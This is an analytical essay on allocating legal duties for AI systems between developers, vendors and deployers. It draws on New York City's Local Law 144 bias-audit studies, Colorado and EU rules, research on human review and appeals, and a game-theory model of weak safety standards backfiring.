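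For continuously updated systems, Kretschmer and colleagues propose replacing the EU's high-risk rules with a single joint duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly. A developer could not use its contracts to pass this duty on to deployers or users. They argue that the company in contact with the public often lacks the knowledge or power to fix a model, and that some corrections require both companies to act. If a hiring tool scores women too low, the employer can lower its threshold that day, but only the vendor or the laboratory can fix the scoring.

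The matrix allocates liability for problems with data, so in the hiring example it does not clearly assign liability when the data is sound and the employer sets a threshold that excludes too many women. The duty to correct also begins only when somebody notices the unlawful outcome, which a small employer may never do. Replacing the high-risk rules would remove the testing that might reveal the outcome.

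Cost is the most common objection to any duty of this kind. Suppose a vendor charges 300 employers $10,000 each a year, and every year three of them each lose a $1 million discrimination case involving its tool. If courts put 30% of the blame on the vendor, its share is $900,000, or $3,000 for each customer. The vendor would probably raise its price by about that much, so careful employers would help pay for careless ones. Under joint liability, if all three employers went bankrupt, the vendor would owe the full $3 million, its entire revenue for the year.

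A vendor facing that risk might refuse small customers or abandon hiring software, even if its tool is fairer than the recruiters it replaces. Kretschmer and colleagues accept a version of this objection, warning that too heavy a burden on developers would favour large firms and slow work in unfamiliar fields. They also say that a deployer who adapts an open model for a specific purpose should be liable first, and that developers should be able to escape liability if they disclose enough about their inputs.

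Developers also object, as they did in Colorado, that they do not control how customers use their products. A duty to correct problems answers this objection better than a duty to pay, because each company can be asked to fix the part it controls. But correcting the tool does not compensate the women it has already rejected.

### Where the opposition goes

Suppose a law costs each of the vendor's 300 customers $20,000 a year in expected claims and paperwork. If standard contracts leave the customers with the whole cost, few would fund a lobbying campaign alone. If they can recover 70% from the vendor, each customer bears $6,000 a year and the vendor bears $4.2 million. By Olson's reasoning, the customers, who are a large and scattered group, then have much less reason to fight the law, while the vendor has a very strong reason to fight it.

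If the vendor then adds $14,000 to every customer's price, the employers pay as much as before. They may still object less, because they pay through a more expensive subscription and no longer fear a large award they cannot recover. A vendor with strong competitors would have to absorb part of the cost, which gives it more reason to fight.

Colorado's failed deal of 2025 is a reason not to expect too much from a right to recover from vendors. The associations representing schools and employers preferred a delay to joint liability. An employer values the right to recover only if it expects to be sued, and most employers that buy hiring software probably do not.

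## Whether duties on deployers protect people

Laws that impose duties on deployers draw opposition from hospitals, banks and employers, so it matters whether those duties help applicants. The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to get yearly bias audits and notify applicants but requires nothing of vendors.

### Who posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

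The sample probably overstated employers' compliance, because the researchers drew it partly from firms whose audits they had already found. However, the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends by email.

The counts are hard to interpret because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives a tool's output. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the scoring tool in the hiring example. One rejects everyone who scores below 70, so it needs an audit. The other draws up a shortlist by giving the score 30% of the weight and a recruiter's own rating 40%, so it doesn't need one.

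Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, still be looking for an auditor, be withholding a bad result, or never have heard of the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so the 18 audits do not establish a rate of 5%. The rate would be 90% if 20 employers used one and 9% if 200 did.

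*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a later figure that partly avoids this problem. The team collected every audit it could find up to November 2024, and could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to a report from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Most of the organisations behind the 2023 reports had in effect accepted that the law applied to them. Some may have stopped using the tool, and a few were vendors that published voluntarily, but a drop of nearly half is a bad sign.

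Employers have this discretion partly because of lobbying. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. Those familiar with the drafting of the city's rules said that AI vendors and large employers had pushed for the narrow definition. Civil society groups warned in public comments that it would let employers exempt themselves, but the city kept it. The warning was accurate, although auditors would sell more audits under a wider definition and some of the researchers had submitted comments. Colorado's 2026 act makes it harder for employers to exempt themselves, because it covers any score that is more than a minimal factor in a decision.

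### What the audits measured

An employer that accepts the duty still has to get the data. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that this was difficult because the law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. One called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance, and others said non-disclosure agreements had kept data from them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law did not settle how auditors should gain access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect. One client with no data on applicants' sex assumed that half were men and half were women.

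Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 published audits, spread over 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some of these audits used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will show roughly equal treatment whatever the tool does. An employer may also publish an audit based on pooled data from several of the tool's customers, with little or none of its own.

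The required measure can also fail to reflect how the employer actually uses the scores. For tools that produce scores, the audit compares how often each group scores above the median. In the hiring example, the median lies between 50 and 70, because 760 of the 1,000 applicants reached 50 and only 168 reached 70. Women's pass rate was 90% of men's at 50 and 68% at 70, so an audit at the median would probably report a ratio between the two. That ratio might look acceptable even though the employer rejects everyone below 70.

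Missing data is a larger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 100 people of unknown sex had applied to the employer that uses a threshold of 50. If all 100 were women who failed, 360 of 600 women would have passed, and the ratio would fall from 90% to 75%. If all were women who passed, it would rise to 96%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds like these for the published ratios and found that 70% of the ratios could be below four fifths. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

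Wright and colleagues found nine ratios below four fifths among 386, and Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These results are closer than they look, because a full audit reports 23 ratios, one for each sex, racial group and combination of the two. If one ratio in 43 is low, as Wright and colleagues found, and the low ones are scattered at random, about two in five full audits will contain at least one.

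Published audits probably also show better results than unpublished ones. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't stop an employer from using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a bad ratio in court. Auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination suit could cost more.

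### How the city enforced it

The chance of a fine was also small. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

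Few real complaints arrived. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has not studied why and declined a recommendation to do so. It also declined to search for violations beyond the complaints it receives, citing limited resources, though it fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt's firm conducts bias audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

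Local Law 144 therefore tested a duty that employers could avoid by deciding it did not apply to them, and that the city hardly enforced. Its poor record is good evidence against copying those features, but weak evidence about how a deployer duty with a fixed scope and an active regulator would work. It is also unclear whether hiring became fairer or less fair. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York City. Applicants there may be better or worse off with human recruiters, whose bias the law does not require anyone to measure.

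### Whether notices help applicants

Newer laws rely heavily on notice. Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and Colorado will require notice from January 2027 and the EU from December 2027 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

In New York, the students often failed to find a notice after clicking through an average of 17 pages. Some employers had put the notice in a page footer, or among privacy notices and diversity statements that the students had trouble distinguishing from it. None of the 13 different audit reports they found explained enough to help applicants decide what to do. Applicants could do little anyway, because the law lets them ask for another form of assessment but does not generally require the employer to provide one.

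Research on other kinds of disclosure gives little reason for optimism. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that people would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy policies they encounter, and a field experiment in which statements about equal opportunity reduced applications from minority job seekers. A notice about AI might likewise discourage people who expect the software to treat them badly, though nobody seems to have tested this in hiring.

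Notice may still be worth having for the few who sue or complain, since people who don't know that software scored them have no reason to question the score. It is also cheap to provide, but there is little sign that notice under Local Law 144 leads to complaints.

### Whether reviewers correct errors

Human review requires more of the deployer, and several experiments have tested whether reviewers notice a biased or mistaken recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. The jobs were imaginary, so participants had less reason to be careful than recruiters would,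 though recruiters with hundreds of CVs to read are not always careful.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone. The prediction also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for White ones.

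People who overrule software do not always improve the decision. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a computer-scored job test. Managers with more overrides hired people who left sooner. The test predicted how long people would stay and did not measure fairness, so the study doesn't show that managers should always follow a score. But it is evidence against treating a high rate of overrides as proof that review works.

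The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave call workers wrong risk scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations needed a supervisor's approval. These workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information they could use to question the score.

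A recruiter who sees only a name and a score has no evidence to check the score against, so Colorado's requirement that a reviewer consider the primary evidence, and not default to the tool's output, matters more than the requirement to have a reviewer. The reviewer also needs time, which an employer that bought the tool to save time may not want to provide.

### How often people appeal

Job applicants in Colorado will get a review only if they ask for one. There seems to be no published count of how often rejected applicants use such a right, but American health insurance provides a comparison. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers denied in 2023. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people, patients or their doctors appealed about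 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed.

An employer that rejects 18,000 applicants a year would face 180 reviews if 1% of them appealed and 2,160 if 12% did. The lower rate seems more likely for jobs, because patients often have a doctor to appeal for them, while job applicants can usually apply elsewhere more easily than they can contest a rejection.

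The reversals suggest that a right to appeal can help the people who use it. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so it doesn't follow that insurers were also wrong in 80% of the cases that went unchallenged. But if even a tenth of those refusals were mistaken, appeals would have missed nearly half of the errors. An audit of everyone's results can find errors that affect people who never complain, which is one reason to regret that Colorado dropped its impact assessments, even though it kept the right to appeal.

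### How a weak standard can lower safety

Even if deployers carry out their duties, the companies that supply them may respond by doing less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this with a model from game theory. The model has a "generalist", which in the hiring example is the laboratory, and a "specialist", which adapts the laboratory's AI model and most closely matches the vendor.

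A regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the laboratory, the vendor or both. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue. The laboratory chooses how much performance and safety to build into its model, the vendor adds more of either, and they sell the product. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Let $\beta_0$ be the level of safety when the laboratory finishes and $\beta_1$ the level in the final product. The laboratory gets a share $\delta$ of the revenue, and the payoffs of the laboratory ($U_G$) and the vendor ($U_D$) are

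$$U_G = \delta r \beta_1 - c_0 \beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta) r \beta_1 - c_1 (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

where $r$ is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the two firms' costs. Because the costs are squared, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm raises safety to 0.25, beyond which the next unit would cost more than the firm's half of the extra revenue. The table gives the outcome for several sets of minimum standards.

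| Minimum for the laboratory | Minimum for the final product, binding the vendor | Safety the laboratory builds in | Final safety | Laboratory's payoff | Vendor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
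| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard of 0.49 can do harm even though the product was already at 0.50, because the laboratory knows the vendor must reach 0.49 whatever the laboratory does. If the laboratory builds in no safety, the vendor pays 0.240 to reach the standard alone and earns 0.245, so it is just worth staying in business. The laboratory saves its whole safety cost and loses almost no revenue.

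With these numbers, a standard on the vendor alone has no effect below 0.375, lowers safety between 0.375 and 0.50, and raises it above that. A standard just over 0.375 makes the product a quarter less safe than it would be with no law. Even when Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate the split to maximise their joint payoff under the 0.49 standard, the laboratory takes 88% of the revenue, the vendor makes no profit, and safety is still 0.49.

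A strict standard on the vendor alone raises safety to 1 in the table, so the model is not evidence against every duty on downstream firms. Under that standard, however, the laboratory takes all the profit. Requiring the laboratory to maintain at least its existing level of safety would also prevent the harm from a weak standard.

#### Why both firms can gain

With minimum safety levels of 0.50 for the laboratory and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each firm's payoff rises from 0.188 to 0.250. The firms could not reach this by agreement alone, because the vendor's promise to reach 1 would not be credible without the law. If the laboratory built in 0.50, the vendor would do better to stop at 0.75, which would give it 0.313 instead of 0.250 and leave the laboratory with 0.125. The laboratory would expect this and invest less.

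Laufer and colleagues prove that in their one-attribute model, for any split that gives both firms a share, some weak standard on the specialist alone backfires. They also prove that small increases in both firms' minimums make both better off. In a version that includes performance, they solved 49,686 games with different standards and splits. Standards again backfired when they were slightly below the unregulated level and fell mostly on the specialist.

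#### What the result assumes

The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they did not, neither firm would build in any safety without a law, and a weak standard could not make things worse. The model fits reliability better than it fits bias in hiring tools. Customers notice when software fails, but employers can seldom see how biased a tool is and so are unlikely to pay much for a fairer one.

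The model also assumes that the vendor can make up for whatever the laboratory leaves out. A vendor can add filters and tests, but it may be unable to remove a bias that came from the training data. A laboratory that cut its own work too far would then lose the vendor's business. The model includes only one laboratory, and a laboratory would have less power over a vendor that could switch to a competitor.

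The model assumes that the regulator enforces the standard perfectly. A laboratory has less reason to rely on a vendor's compliance if nobody checks it, as in New York. The model also has no separate employer, so it applies to a law on deployers only by analogy. An employer can read CVs and change a threshold, but it usually cannot improve the AI system it uses.

Laufer and colleagues offer no data, so their paper shows only that weak downstream duties could lower safety, not that any law has done so. The paper also suggests that the laboratory in the table would have reason to lobby for a weak standard on its customers, because it gains from one, while the vendor would resist. This prediction fits the behaviour of the large developers that asked European legislators to regulate applications instead of models, though they also had simpler reasons to want fewer duties.

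### Regulating the firms in the middle

Williams and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by comparing three ways to deal with firms that modify someone else's model: regulating those firms directly, making the original developer limit the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

Direct regulation puts the duty on whoever modified the model. If a laboratory trained its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and a downstream firm undid that training, the duty would fall on the downstream firm. Aviation regulators follow this approach when they certify a modification to an aircraft separately from the original design. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, and many know too little about the underlying model to test their changes properly.

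If legislators regulate the original developer instead of the customers who modify its AI system, the developer could restrict what customers may change or build in safeguards that are hard to remove. But it might be too restrictive, and if its safeguards failed, the regulator would have no direct power over the customer who modified the system.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both original developers and the firms that modify their models. They also recommend that whenever legislators regulate original developers, the duties cover the risks of modification. They would add direct duties on modifiers only where these firms could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The table gives some support to starting with the laboratory, since a minimum of 0.50 for it alone raises final safety to 0.75, but it also supports extending duties beyond the laboratory.

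Their advice suits dangerous capabilities better than consequential decisions about people. They write mainly about harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a few modifications to a model could do great damage and a regulator can wait for signs of danger. They leave out organisations that use a model unchanged, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool and sets the threshold for rejecting applicants. By the time anyone noticed a pattern in the rejections, many applicants would already have lost their chance of the job.

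### What deployer duties can still do

The strongest argument for duties on deployers is that some harms arise only where people use the system. The threshold example shows this with arithmetic, and hospital studies show it with real patients, since Epic's sepsis model was more accurate at some hospitals than at others in the same network. There is much less evidence that a legal duty makes deployers find such harms. New York's audits often did not measure the employer's own use of the system, and small employers have too few applicants for a reliable test. Surveys also suggest that most American hospitals using predictive models were already testing them before a federal rule gave them a reason to.

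Deployers are also local, so an authority can reach them when it cannot reach the developer. Groves and colleagues say New York City put the duties on employers mainly because most vendors are based elsewhere. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose application software automatically rejected older candidates, paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The settlement is good evidence that regulators can hold a deployer responsible, but the case rested on ordinary discrimination law. The city's Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue, and *Mobley v. Workday* shows that applicants can sometimes bring claims against the vendor too.

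A deployer with legal duties may also demand more from its suppliers. The Dutch government's negotiations with Microsoft are the best example, but few customers are that large. The evidence from New York is more modest. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had pressed vendors hard for data and got it, and that the audits had prompted clients to write down how their tools worked and let staff question them. Five of the first 19 audits that Wright and colleagues found came from vendors that the law did not bind, presumably because their customers wanted them. This suggests that the duty changed conversations between employers and vendors, but nobody has shown that it changed the tools.

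Publicity aimed at developers has a better record. In 2018, *Gender Shades* reported that face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ often misclassified darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had since released new versions, which cut those errors by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, employers publish audit results on their own separate websites. Gerchick and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to collect them, so a vendor whose tool does badly at several customers has little reason to fear that anyone will notice.
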